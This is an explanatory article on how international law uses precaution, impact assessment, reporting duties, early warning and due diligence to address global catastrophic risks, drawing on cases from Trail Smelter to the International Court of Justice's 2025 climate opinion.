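# Precautionary and early-warning tools in international law for global catastrophic risks

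## What the tools are and why international law needs them

Anticipatory tools in international law are legal devices that operate before harm occurs. The five main ones are the precautionary principle, impact assessment, stress testing, reporting duties and early-warning systems. States developed most of them to deal with pollution, disease, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Scholars and United Nations bodies have since begun to ask how well international law addresses much larger dangers, which they call global catastrophic risks.

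A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm so widespread or severe that it would seriously damage human well-being across the world. Some researchers prefer to define it by a death toll. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office, traces one common threshold, the death of 10% of the world's population, to a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Other scholars have proposed 25%. Covid-19, which killed 7 to 20 million people, falls far short of the 10% threshold, as does the 1918 influenza, which by the highest estimate killed 100 million people, or about 5.4% of everyone alive. The looser definition suits a treaty better, because nobody knows the death toll until the event is over.

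Such risks differ in speed and cause. A pandemic can cross the world in weeks, and the first country to detect it may have reasons to keep quiet. Astronomers can calculate the path of a large asteroid, perhaps long in advance. Its dust would do more harm than the impact itself, by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. With an engineered technology such as advanced artificial intelligence, people create the hazard themselves, usually lawfully and for good reasons, and nobody can predict how it will develop. International law also covers these risks unevenly. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey from 2019, found reasonable international arrangements for spotting asteroids but almost none for high-level machine intelligence. They also found no central body with the power to foresee such risks or coordinate a response.

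### How states make and enforce international law

International law has no legislature or police force. Each state is sovereign, which means that no outside authority can give it orders without its consent. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to join it. Customary international law is unwritten. Its rules bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, so a state can have a customary duty without having joined a treaty.

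States also adopt many instruments that do not bind them, such as declarations, resolutions and technical standards. These still matter because treaty drafters and judges borrow from them. For example, international judges rely on the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who codify and develop international law for the UN General Assembly. The Assembly took note of the articles, but they had not led to a treaty when the Commission updated its record of the project, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, in 2015.

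Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks a binding rule must stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation for any damage it caused, and may have to promise not to repeat the conduct. An international court can order this only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, can also give advisory opinions, which are authoritative but not binding. Its opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) sets out at length the current law on preventing environmental harm.

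Usually only an injured state can bring a claim. Erga omnes obligations are an exception. A state owes them to the international community as a whole, so any other state can bring a claim over a breach. The Court classed the duty to protect the climate system as erga omnes. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop, but cannot claim compensation for itself.

### The Trail Smelter rule

The law on cross-border environmental harm began with a dispute over fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States border. The smelter's sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the two governments set up a three-member tribunal to decide the remaining questions. In 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 for damage up to 1937, according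 to InforMEA, the UN's portal on environmental treaties. The tribunal then had to decide whether the smelter must refrain from causing damage in future.

The tribunal in the *Trail smelter case* (Reports of International Arbitral Awards, 1941) knew of no international decision on air pollution, so it drew on disputes between American states before the US Supreme Court. It held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

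The tribunal took that standard of proof from a case in which New York tried to stop a New Jersey sewage scheme. Some experts expected the scheme to foul New York Bay, others who were equally reliable were confident that it would not, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene for lack of proof. So before the test entered international law in 1941, a claimant had already failed it because scientists disagreed about a future harm, as they normally do about catastrophic risks.

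The award did include one forward-looking measure, a permanent system of controls on the smelter, with automatic recorders measuring sulphur dioxide in the valley. Before settling the details, the tribunal had scientists study the fumes for more than two years, using balloons, aircraft flights and crop inspections. But it could do this only because damage had already occurred and both governments had agreed in advance to accept its decision.

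### Where breach and reparation fall short

Reparation, in the classic formula, must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". This standard works tolerably for scorched crops but less well for environmental damage in general, which, as the International Court of Justice observed, is often hard to reverse. If restoration is impossible, the responsible state must instead pay compensation for financially assessable losses. That remedy makes little sense for a global catastrophe, because the injured state may no longer function, the responsible state may be in ruins too, and no state could pay for the loss. The prospect of owing compensation would also do little to deter a government that did not expect to survive the catastrophe.

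Another problem is that state responsibility attaches to wrongful acts, and many dangerous activities are legal. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), an account by the rapporteur who saw the 2001 articles to completion, describes how the International Law Commission opened a separate project in 1978 on harm from acts that international law does not prohibit. The Commission's work on responsibility did not adequately cover a state that took due care and still caused serious damage abroad. Responsibility is even harder to apply to an asteroid, which involves no wrongdoer.

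Lawful acts that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in total, as with greenhouse gas emissions. The Court held that the duty to prevent harm covers cumulative effects, and that an injured state may pursue each state that broke its obligations. It rejected some states' argument that no one could sensibly assign responsibility for a harm with so many contributors. A claim for reparation will still be hard to win, because the claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own loss, and the Court conceded that this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution.

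The last difficulty is that a catastrophe may have no precedent. At Trail, the experts could measure the same fumes season after season. By contrast, critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, tried to stop it in several courts because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly judged it safe. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis on the affair, does not dispute their judgment but asks how any judge could have checked it. Few people could follow the science, and most of them were the people whose work was being challenged. Without an agreed probability, a court may feel bound to dismiss the fear as speculation. That is sensible for most fears, but the court would also dismiss a well-founded one.

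The International Court of Justice has said explicitly, however, that a state can commit a wrongful act without causing any harm, for example by failing to carry out an impact assessment. A breach can therefore occur years before a catastrophe if a rule already required the state to act by then. Anticipatory tools supply such rules. The idea that a breach can precede harm took time to gain acceptance. Pemmaraju recounts that the Commission's first rapporteur on the subject proposed in the early 1980s that a failure to take preventive steps should give other states no right of action. His successor would have allowed a claim only once harm had followed.

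### Prevention, precaution and due diligence

The duty to prevent is the modern successor to the Trail Smelter rule. Customary law requires every state to stop activities under its control from causing significant harm to the environment of other states or of areas beyond national control. The duty arises from a risk of harm, so it applies before any injury occurs.

Prevention deals with a known risk, where reliable evidence shows that an activity could cause serious harm, even if the harm is unlikely. Precaution deals with an uncertain risk, where scientists do not yet know whether the activity is dangerous or how dangerous it is. The precautionary principle, which some states prefer to call the precautionary approach, is the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Its best-known wording is in the non-binding Rio Declaration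 of 1992, and courts have since connected the principle with the duty to prevent.

Uncertainty is different from low probability. If astronomers calculate that an asteroid has one chance in a thousand of hitting the Earth, the risk is small but well understood, and acting on it is prevention. Acting is precaution when no such figure exists, as when engineers cannot say whether a new technology could escape control. The International Law Commission covered low-probability risks like the asteroid by defining risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". It did not make states responsible for consequences that no properly informed observer could have foreseen, but they must keep checking for new risks. For example, the duty of prevention would begin to apply to a reservoir that nobody had reason to worry about if an earthquake made it dangerous or new research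 exposed a flaw in its design.

The articles cover harm to people, property and the environment, but only where it results from an activity's physical consequences. The Commission left out harm from monetary or social policy to keep the subject manageable, so the articles would not cover a financial collapse that spread from one country to the rest.

The duty to prevent is an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to make a proper effort, whatever the outcome. An obligation of result instead requires the state to achieve a specified outcome. The Paris Agreement on climate change contains both kinds. Each party must submit a national climate plan, which is an obligation of result, and must then do its best to carry the plan out, which is an obligation of conduct.

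Due diligence is the standard for judging that conduct. It requires a state to use the means at its disposal, but not to guarantee success. According to the International Court of Justice, a diligent state passes suitable laws and enforces them, including against private companies. It seeks out scientific information, assesses risks, and notifies and consults other states where necessary. The standard rises with the probability and gravity of the harm, and with the state's wealth and technical capacity.

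Governments have long argued for a lower standard. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had supplied to the Confederacy in the American Civil War, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal rejected this, saying that a state whose laws are inadequate has to change them. The same principle applied after chemicals spilled from a Sandoz warehouse into the Rhine in 1986, when the Swiss government accepted that it had lacked due diligence because it had not regulated the industry adequately.

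This standard is weak for catastrophic risks because a state can do everything diligence requires and the disaster can still happen, without any breach. A duty to guarantee the result would hardly help, since it would add only a claim for reparation, which is worth least after a catastrophe. It is more useful to specify beforehand what diligence requires, in enough detail for other states to see whether a government is doing it.

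### The five tools

Each tool turns part of that general standard into a more specific task. The treaties in the table are examples, and most of the tools appear in several other treaties.

| Tool | Question it answers | Who must act | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary principle | Should we act although the science is unsettled? | Governments and treaty bodies | Before anyone has proved the danger | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) |
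| Impact assessment | What would this activity do? | The state that would authorise it, usually through the developer | Before approval | Espoo Convention on cross-border impact assessment (1991) |
| Stress test | Would an existing system withstand a specified extreme event? | Operators and national regulators | While the system is running | Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), through its safety reviews |
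| Reporting duty | What is happening, and who needs to know? | The state that holds the information | At fixed intervals or when an event occurs | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) |
| Early-warning system | Do the signals add up to a danger that calls for an alarm? | An international body with authority to raise it | Continuously | International Health Regulations (2005) |

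The nuclear safety example fits only loosely, because the convention requires safety assessments throughout a plant's life but does not prescribe a stress test by name. The health regulations are binding rules under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO). They let the WHO's head declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the organisation's formal alarm.

The table lists the tools in roughly the order in which someone drafting a treaty would encounter them. Precaution comes first because it supplies the reason to act before there is proof, and the drafter must then decide how much caution the risk warrants. Impact assessment covers activities that have not started, and stress testing covers systems already in operation. Both produce information that stays within the state unless the treaty creates a duty to report it. Those reports go unread unless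 an early-warning system makes someone responsible for assessing them. A warning changes little by itself, so the drafter also needs triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that start a legal consequence when met. All of these tools depend on states agreeing to be bound.

States seldom negotiate rules on prevention before rules on warning. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, they concluded a treaty on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. They took another eight years to conclude one on reactor safety.

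## Establishing a duty to act before harm is proved

Under the precautionary principle, unsettled science is not an excuse for delay. States have endorsed the principle in many declarations and treaties but have never agreed whether it binds them where no treaty includes it. International courts have avoided that question for nearly three decades, but they have made precaution part of due diligence, which binds every state through the duty to prevent harm.

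### From German law to the Rio Declaration

Lawyers usually trace the precautionary principle to West Germany, as Amador Hasbun does in *The Precautionary Principle in the SPS Agreement*. German lawmakers in the 1970s used the word *Vorsorge*, which means both foresight and taking care in advance. A 1974 federal law on air pollution and noise required operators of industrial plants to take precautions against harmful effects, as well as avert dangers that the authorities could already demonstrate. In the early 1980s the government applied this idea to power stations. It ordered expensive cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions because West Germans feared their forests were dying, although scientists still disagreed about how much acid rain was to blame.

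The idea became international through a series of conferences on North Sea pollution. West Germany hosted the first in Bremen in 1984. In London in 1987, ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" linked them to damage. In The Hague in 1990, they promised to act on toxic substances that persist and build up in living tissue, even if no evidence proved that these substances caused damage. The declarations were not legally binding and covered only some of the pollutants in one sea.

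The UN General Assembly had already adopted the broader and much stricter World Charter for Nature in 1982. Under the charter, an activity should not go ahead if its possible harmful effects are "not fully understood". Few new technologies would pass that test if governments took it literally. In 1992, states settled on the milder wording of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration.

### The wording of Principle 15

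Principle 15 has two sentences. The first tells states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". The second says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a state may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Almost every phrase limits or shapes the duty:

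- "Threats" means that someone must first point to a danger. Principle 15 does not say how much evidence this takes.
- "Serious or irreversible damage" is the threshold. Either quality is enough, and any global catastrophe would have at least the first.
- "Lack of full scientific certainty" describes nearly all science. It covers a well-supported theory with a few gaps as well as an early suspicion that few researchers have tested.
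- "Shall not be used as a reason for postponing" rules out one argument for delay. A government may still delay for other reasons, such as lack of money, and Principle 15 does not say which measure it must eventually take.
- "Cost-effective" requires some comparison of costs and results, which is difficult if nobody knows how likely the harm is.
- "According to their capabilities" asks more of some states than of others. A chamber of the law of the sea tribunal later explained that what counts is the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state has in the relevant field. For a hazardous technology that only a few countries have mastered, those countries would therefore carry most of the burden.
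- "Environmental degradation" leaves out harm that reaches people by some other route.

The declaration is not binding, so its practical effect depends on what states put into treaties. In the same year, states wrote a similar rule into the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Treaties can also go further. Earlier treaties on dumping waste at sea allowed dumping unless the material was on a list of dangerous substances, but a 1996 protocol requires parties to ban all dumping except for a short list of materials. Anyone who wants to dump something else must first get it added to the list.

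### Precaution in trade disputes

The European Communities, which later became part of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The main question was whether the ban complied with the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement), which requires governments to base health measures on a risk assessment. The Europeans argued that the precautionary principle had become customary law, so they did not need every scientist to agree about the risk. The United States replied that precaution was more an "approach" than a "principle". Canada called it an emerging principle of law.

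The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the case, *EC-Hormones*, in 1998. It thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide whether the precautionary principle was customary law, and noted that the International Court of Justice had not decided the question a year earlier in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube. It did rule that the principle could not override the requirement for a risk assessment. The Europeans lost but kept the ban, and the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European trade a year.

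The ruling still left some room for precaution. The Appellate Body said that governments may choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide. It also told future panels, the bodies that first hear WTO disputes, to bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act prudently when there is a risk of irreversible harm, such as loss of life. Those remarks would help a government restricting trade to guard against a catastrophe, but it would still need a risk assessment or an exception.

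That exception, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, lets a government adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must base the measure on the information available, look for the further information it needs to assess the risk more objectively, and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Europeans did not rely on Article 5.7 because, as Prevost (2005) explains, they had classed their ban as final. For a treaty on an unfamiliar danger, Article 5.7 is in one respect a better model than Principle 15, because it requires a government that acts on thin evidence to seek better evidence.

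In a 2003 dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body held that the exception in Article 5.7 applies only when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone does not meet this test. This could be a problem with catastrophic risks, because researchers may know enough about a technology to write an adequate assessment and still have no idea how likely the worst outcome is.

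In *EC-Biotech*, decided by a WTO panel in 2006, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving genetically modified crops, and bans that six European countries had kept on products already approved. The panel found that the delays were undue. It also rejected the national bans, because European scientific committees had already assessed the products, so the evidence was sufficient to assess their risks. The panel declined to rule on whether the precautionary principle is customary law, saying that the legal debate was still going on. The Europeans also cited the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on modified organisms that provides for precaution. The panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account, since the complaining countries were not parties to it. States that have not joined a precautionary treaty can therefore still use trade law against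 those that have.

### Tuna and pulp mills

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) hears disputes under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked it to stop Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. All three countries agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever. Japan said its programme would do no further harm and would show how well the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand said it might endanger the species, and asked the tribunal to order all three countries to follow the precautionary principle.

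In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), the ITLOS judges told the parties to act with "prudence and caution" without adopting the precautionary principle by name. Although the judges said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, they ordered the parties to keep within their last agreed catch limits. They allowed experimental fishing only if the other parties agreed or the catch counted towards the national quota.

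The order shows that a court can act on a scientific dispute without settling it, which was difficult in the collider cases. But the judges in the tuna case had an easier task, because nobody disputed that the stock was in danger and the order was only meant to preserve the status quo until an arbitral tribunal could hear the case. Judge Tullio Treves pointed out in a separate opinion that precaution is inherent in interim orders. The tribunal decided in August 2000 that it had no jurisdiction, and revoked the order.

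The International Court of Justice gave precaution a limited role in *Pulp Mills* (2010). Argentina objected to a large mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. It argued that the two countries' river treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. The Court accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina showed that Uruguay had failed to inform and notify it properly, but could not prove that the mill had caused harmful pollution, and the mill stayed open.

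This is a serious limitation for catastrophic risks. The company carrying out a dangerous activity and the government supervising it usually hold the best evidence about it, so a worried neighbouring state may have little to show a court. The Court did say that Uruguay should co-operate in providing evidence, but Argentina still bore the burden of proof.

### How precaution became part of due diligence

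The turning point came when Nauru, one of the world's smallest states, raised a question about deep-seabed mining. As French (2011) explains in *From the Depths*, Nauru had sponsored a company that wanted to explore for minerals there, and then became concerned that it might face liabilities it could not afford. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining beyond national waters, referred the question to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

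In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber held that the International Seabed Authority's mining regulations had turned Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement, into a binding duty by requiring sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach it describes. The chamber also said that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence even where the regulations do not apply. A sponsoring state must therefore take measures when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and it breaches its duty if it disregards those risks.

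That phrase gives some indication of how much evidence a threat requires, which Principle 15 does not. The bar is low, far below the "clear and convincing evidence" of the Trail Smelter award. But the chamber did not define "plausible", so a government and its critics could easily disagree about whether a particular warning qualifies.

The chamber also considered whether poorer countries should get easier rules. It accepted that precaution itself might demand more of developed states, but refused to lower the general standard for sponsors, reasoning that companies would otherwise set up in whichever country regulated them least. The same could happen with any hazardous industry that can move between countries.

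In 2024 a group of small island states obtained an advisory opinion on greenhouse gases and the sea from the full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). ITLOS (2024) held that states "must apply the precautionary approach" in regulating this pollution, and that scientific certainty is not required. The law of the sea convention does not mention precaution, but the judges found it implicit in the convention's definition of pollution, which includes potential harm. They only repeated the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 remark that treaties had "initiated a trend" towards making precaution customary law, and did not say how far the trend had gone.

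### The International Court of Justice's climate opinion

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to all states. It held that the duty to prevent harm extends to the climate system, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes from the Trail smelter.

The duty arises from a risk of significant harm, including where some harm has already happened and more may follow. To decide whether an activity poses such a risk, a state must consider both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. It must also consider risks that today's activities may create in the distant future. For the facts, the Court relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.

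The Court removed a doubt by stating that a state can commit a breach without causing harm. Jutta Brunnée writes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that *Pulp Mills* and a later ruling on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua had appeared to suggest that there could be no breach without harm.

The standard of care rises with the probability and gravity of the harm, and as scientific knowledge improves. It is more demanding for every state once generally recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or use scientific information may have an excuse for failing to act. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent".

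Climate change was a convenient case for setting a strict standard, because the evidence is strong and the harm is severe. The Court did not have to decide what states owe when the harm would be enormous but is improbable, or when nobody can estimate its probability. One approach is to multiply the probability of harm by its severity, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people counts the same as the certain death of a million. The Court's wording allows that calculation but does not require it. A state could argue that its duty is much weaker when the danger is speculative, and the opinion does not clearly settle the question.

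Precaution fills part of this gap. The Court said that states are "required" to act where there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk, and that they "should" not refrain from or delay acting because of scientific uncertainty. The 2011 chamber had said that a state sponsoring seabed mining fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risks, and the Court applied this to any state. The Court concluded that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in determining the standard of conduct that the duty to prevent requires.

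The Court also expected states to use "prudence and caution" with technologies that reduce one danger but create others. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, reads this as a warning against a country acting alone, for example to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

### Precaution as a standard and as a rule

As the law stands after 2025, a state bringing a claim over a lack of precaution must argue that the other state broke its duty to prevent harm, and that ignoring early signs of danger was part of that failure. If precaution were a free-standing rule of customary law, the state could base its claim on a breach of that rule alone.

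Suppose a country licenses the outdoor use of engineered microbes that break down plastic waste. Two sound laboratory studies suggest that the microbes could spread abroad and damage crops, but nobody can say how likely this is. Under the Trail Smelter test, a neighbouring country would have no case. Under due diligence with precaution, the licensing state would have to examine the studies and take appropriate measures, such as containment or a limited trial. It would be in breach if it ignored them, even before any harm occurred, but probably not if it took proper care and the microbes escaped anyway. The law does not specify whether the state should have refused the licence.

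This arrangement applies even to states that have signed no relevant treaty, because the duty to prevent is customary law. But precaution applies only where that duty does, which is mainly to significant environmental harm. Precaution is also just one of several factors in judging whether a government's overall conduct was good enough.

The dispute about customary status matters less than it did, but it is not over. In *EC-Hormones* the Appellate Body listed scholars on both sides. Philippe Sands and James Cameron thought that states already followed the principle widely enough to make it custom. Others, including Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle, doubted this, partly because the principle had so many versions. The 2025 opinion gives some support to each side. The Court named precaution among the "guiding principles" for interpreting the law but did not call it a customary rule, though it did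 call the duty to co-operate one. Unlike precaution, the polluter-pays principle was left out of the applicable law.

The burden of proof may also be shifting. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, highlights a passage saying that a state outside the climate treaties has to demonstrate that its policies satisfy customary law if it does not co-operate with the treaty parties in an equivalent way. Foster asks whether the Court was signalling a reversal of the usual burden. If it was, such a state would be in roughly the position Argentina wanted for Uruguay. But the comparison depends on a detailed set of treaties that most states have joined, and few other catastrophic risks are covered by such treaties.

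Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, finds that the opinion also leaves unclear what the duty to prevent requires and how a court could check compliance. He interprets the opinion as suggesting that courts could use a set of indicators to judge a state's efforts as a whole. That is feasible for climate change, where governments publish emissions figures and targets, but for a new technology somebody would first have to decide what to measure.

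### Beyond the environment

The International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide is the best evidence that a duty to prevent can exist outside environmental law. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide, though it had not committed genocide itself. That duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use whatever means it reasonably has to deter the likely perpetrators.

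Because the duty also arises when a state "should normally have learned" of the danger, a government cannot escape it by not looking. This wording also gives warnings legal effect, since a government that has received a credible report of serious danger can hardly claim that it did not know. The judgment also extends the duty beyond a state's own territory. Serbia's duty rested on its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, which it had supported with money and supplies.

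Two limits make the judgment less useful for catastrophic risks. The Court said it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting a general rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent. It also held that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place, so a government that ignores a warning commits no breach if no genocide follows. The climate opinion is stricter on that point. The Court also refused Bosnia compensation because nobody had shown that Serbian action would have stopped the killings.

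The Court nevertheless quoted the genocide judgment in 2025 to explain what due diligence means for the environment. The standard of care can evidently carry over from one field to another, even though each duty has its own source and conditions. The International Law Commission's 2024 report included a paper by Penelope Ridings on due diligence across international law. *Resilience of UNCLOS in the Context of the Ocean-Climate Nexus* (2025) cites this paper in discussing the law of the sea.

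An older and more general duty dates from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This duty covers many kinds of harm, but the word "knowingly" makes it poorly suited to dangers that scientists only suspect.

The law's protection therefore depends on the type of catastrophe. The duty to prevent clearly applies to attempts to alter the climate that might disrupt rainfall abroad. It probably also applies to research that could release a dangerous virus, because the Commission's articles cover physical harm to people and the Court has described the environment as including human health, but no international court has tested this. The duty does not extend to financial crashes or asteroids. Lawyers disagree about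 whether it covers advanced AI, whose harms could be both physical and non-physical.

The precautionary principle has an even narrower legal basis. In 1998 the Appellate Body observed that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". The later rulings from ITLOS and the International Court of Justice all concerned the environment, so they did not provide a formulation for other fields. States that want precaution to apply to another kind of danger would be safest writing it into a treaty, much as the Seabed Authority wrote it into its mining regulations, and specifying in the treaty who has to prove what.

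## Deciding how much caution a risk warrants

States that write precaution into a treaty have to decide how grave a threat must be, how much evidence to require, what measures should follow, who has to prove what, and when to review the measures. They have made these choices in many different ways. About 60 multilateral treaties contain the precautionary principle, according to de Sadeleer's *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, and treaties and declarations define it in more than a dozen ways.

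### The drafter's choices

The wording varies a great deal, even between texts that states negotiated within a few years of each other.

| Text | How grave a threat | How much evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | States may not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| OSPAR Convention on the north-east Atlantic (1992) | Hazards to human health, or harm to living resources and marine ecosystems | Reasonable grounds for concern | States must take preventive measures |
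| UN Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) | No threshold | Uncertain, unreliable or inadequate information | States must be more cautious and may not postpone conservation measures |
| Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms (2000) | Potential adverse effects on biodiversity | Less than scientific certainty | A country may refuse an import, but does not have to |

A low threshold of gravity suits a treaty about one sea or one industry, while a treaty on global catastrophes can set a much higher one. But "catastrophic" is vague. On one account, which Wilson cites in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, an event that killed 10,000 people would not qualify and one that killed 10 million would, which leaves a wide range of events in between unclassified.

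The term "irreversible" is also unclear. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that, taken literally, it covers every loss, because nobody can get lost time back. He finds two more useful meanings. The economic meaning concerns choices that are worth paying to keep open while information is missing, as when an investor buys land with gold under it before mining is profitable. The ethical meaning concerns losses that differ in kind from a loss of money, such as the extinction of a species. The economic meaning fits an engineered organism that spreads by itself, because a government that delays the release can still allow it later, but nobody can recall the organism once it is out.

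The amount of evidence required is best decided together with the measure it would justify. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The Institute of International Law's resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) has a similar structure. It does not bind states, because the institute is an association of scholars and practitioners. Under the resolution, "plausible indications" that a proposed activity may harm the high seas, the deep seabed or the atmosphere outside national airspace are enough to require an assessment. If the assessment finds a risk, the state must notify all other states. If the harm may be serious or irreversible,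 due diligence also includes precautionary measures.

The burden of proof usually falls on whoever objects to an activity, which is why Argentina could not stop the pulp mill in Uruguay. A treaty can reverse this and make the company or government behind the activity prove that it is safe. The American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener recognised that this could lead to over-regulation, but Sunstein notes that he endorsed the idea anyway, because the party proposing an activity is best placed to produce information about it. A less drastic rule would require that party to do the research and publish it, but not to prove safety.

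States should review both their refusals and their permits. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a country that has refused an import must reconsider in light of new scientific evidence if the exporting country asks. This protects exporters from bans that are no longer justified. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention require states to review permits they have already issued for hazardous activities. Otherwise the oldest installations, licensed before anyone suspected a danger, could escape the new rules.

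### Weak and strong versions

The weak version of the precautionary principle means only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the standard example. Sunstein calls this version a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire, but he thinks it is useful against people who demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

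The strong version puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, who must show that it is safe. The best-known example is the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy-makers and environmentalists from North America and Europe drew up in 1998, according to *Precautionary Principles*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small. *The Precautionary Principle*, a brief from the think tank IISD, describes a similar Swedish law from 1969, which let the authorities restrict or even ban an activity because of the mere risk of an environmental hazard.

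Sunstein also sets out four intermediate versions, which the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. The weakest is the Rio idea that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The next adds a margin of safety, keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. A stricter version requires the best available technology for any activity that might do substantial harm, unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. The strictest bans such an activity unless its supporters can show this. Applegate writes in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* that the core of the principle is that governments should restrict potentially serious activities until the uncertainty is "largely resolved", which is close to the strict end of this range.

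Two laboratory studies suggest that the plastic-eating microbes from the previous section could damage crops abroad. Under the weak version, the government cannot cite gaps in the science as a reason to ignore the studies, but it may still license the microbes with safeguards. Under the strong version, it must refuse a license until the company proves that the microbes are safe. The definition of "safe" then matters a great deal, because the company might be able to show that there is no appreciable risk, but nobody could show that there is no risk at all.

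The strong version is attractive for catastrophic risks because wrongly permitting a dangerous technology might be a mistake that nobody survives to correct, whereas wrongly delaying a safe one means losing some years of its benefits. But the strong version would also delay new technologies that would reduce catastrophic risks, such as better vaccines.

### The Commission's definition of risk

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the duty to prevent applies to activities that carry a risk of significant cross-border harm. Article 2 says this risk includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission explained that the threshold depends on the combined effect of the probability and magnitude of an accident, an idea it borrowed from a 1990 European code on accidental river and lake pollution.

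The two kinds of risk in Article 2 are points on a spectrum. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be "serious" or "substantial". Article 2 covers both a factory that is likely to pollute a neighbour's river and a plant that will probably never have an accident but would devastate a region if it did. The Commission deliberately excluded activities with a very low probability of causing harm that would be merely significant. Otherwise, states would have had a duty to prevent harm from virtually every activity on their territory.

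A low probability of harm does not lower the standard of care. The Commission expected states to regulate "ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely cause harm but cause grave harm when they do, much more strictly than ordinary ones. One of its examples is a stockpile of weapons, which is covered even if it never leads to war because the explosives could cause a disastrous accident where they are stored.

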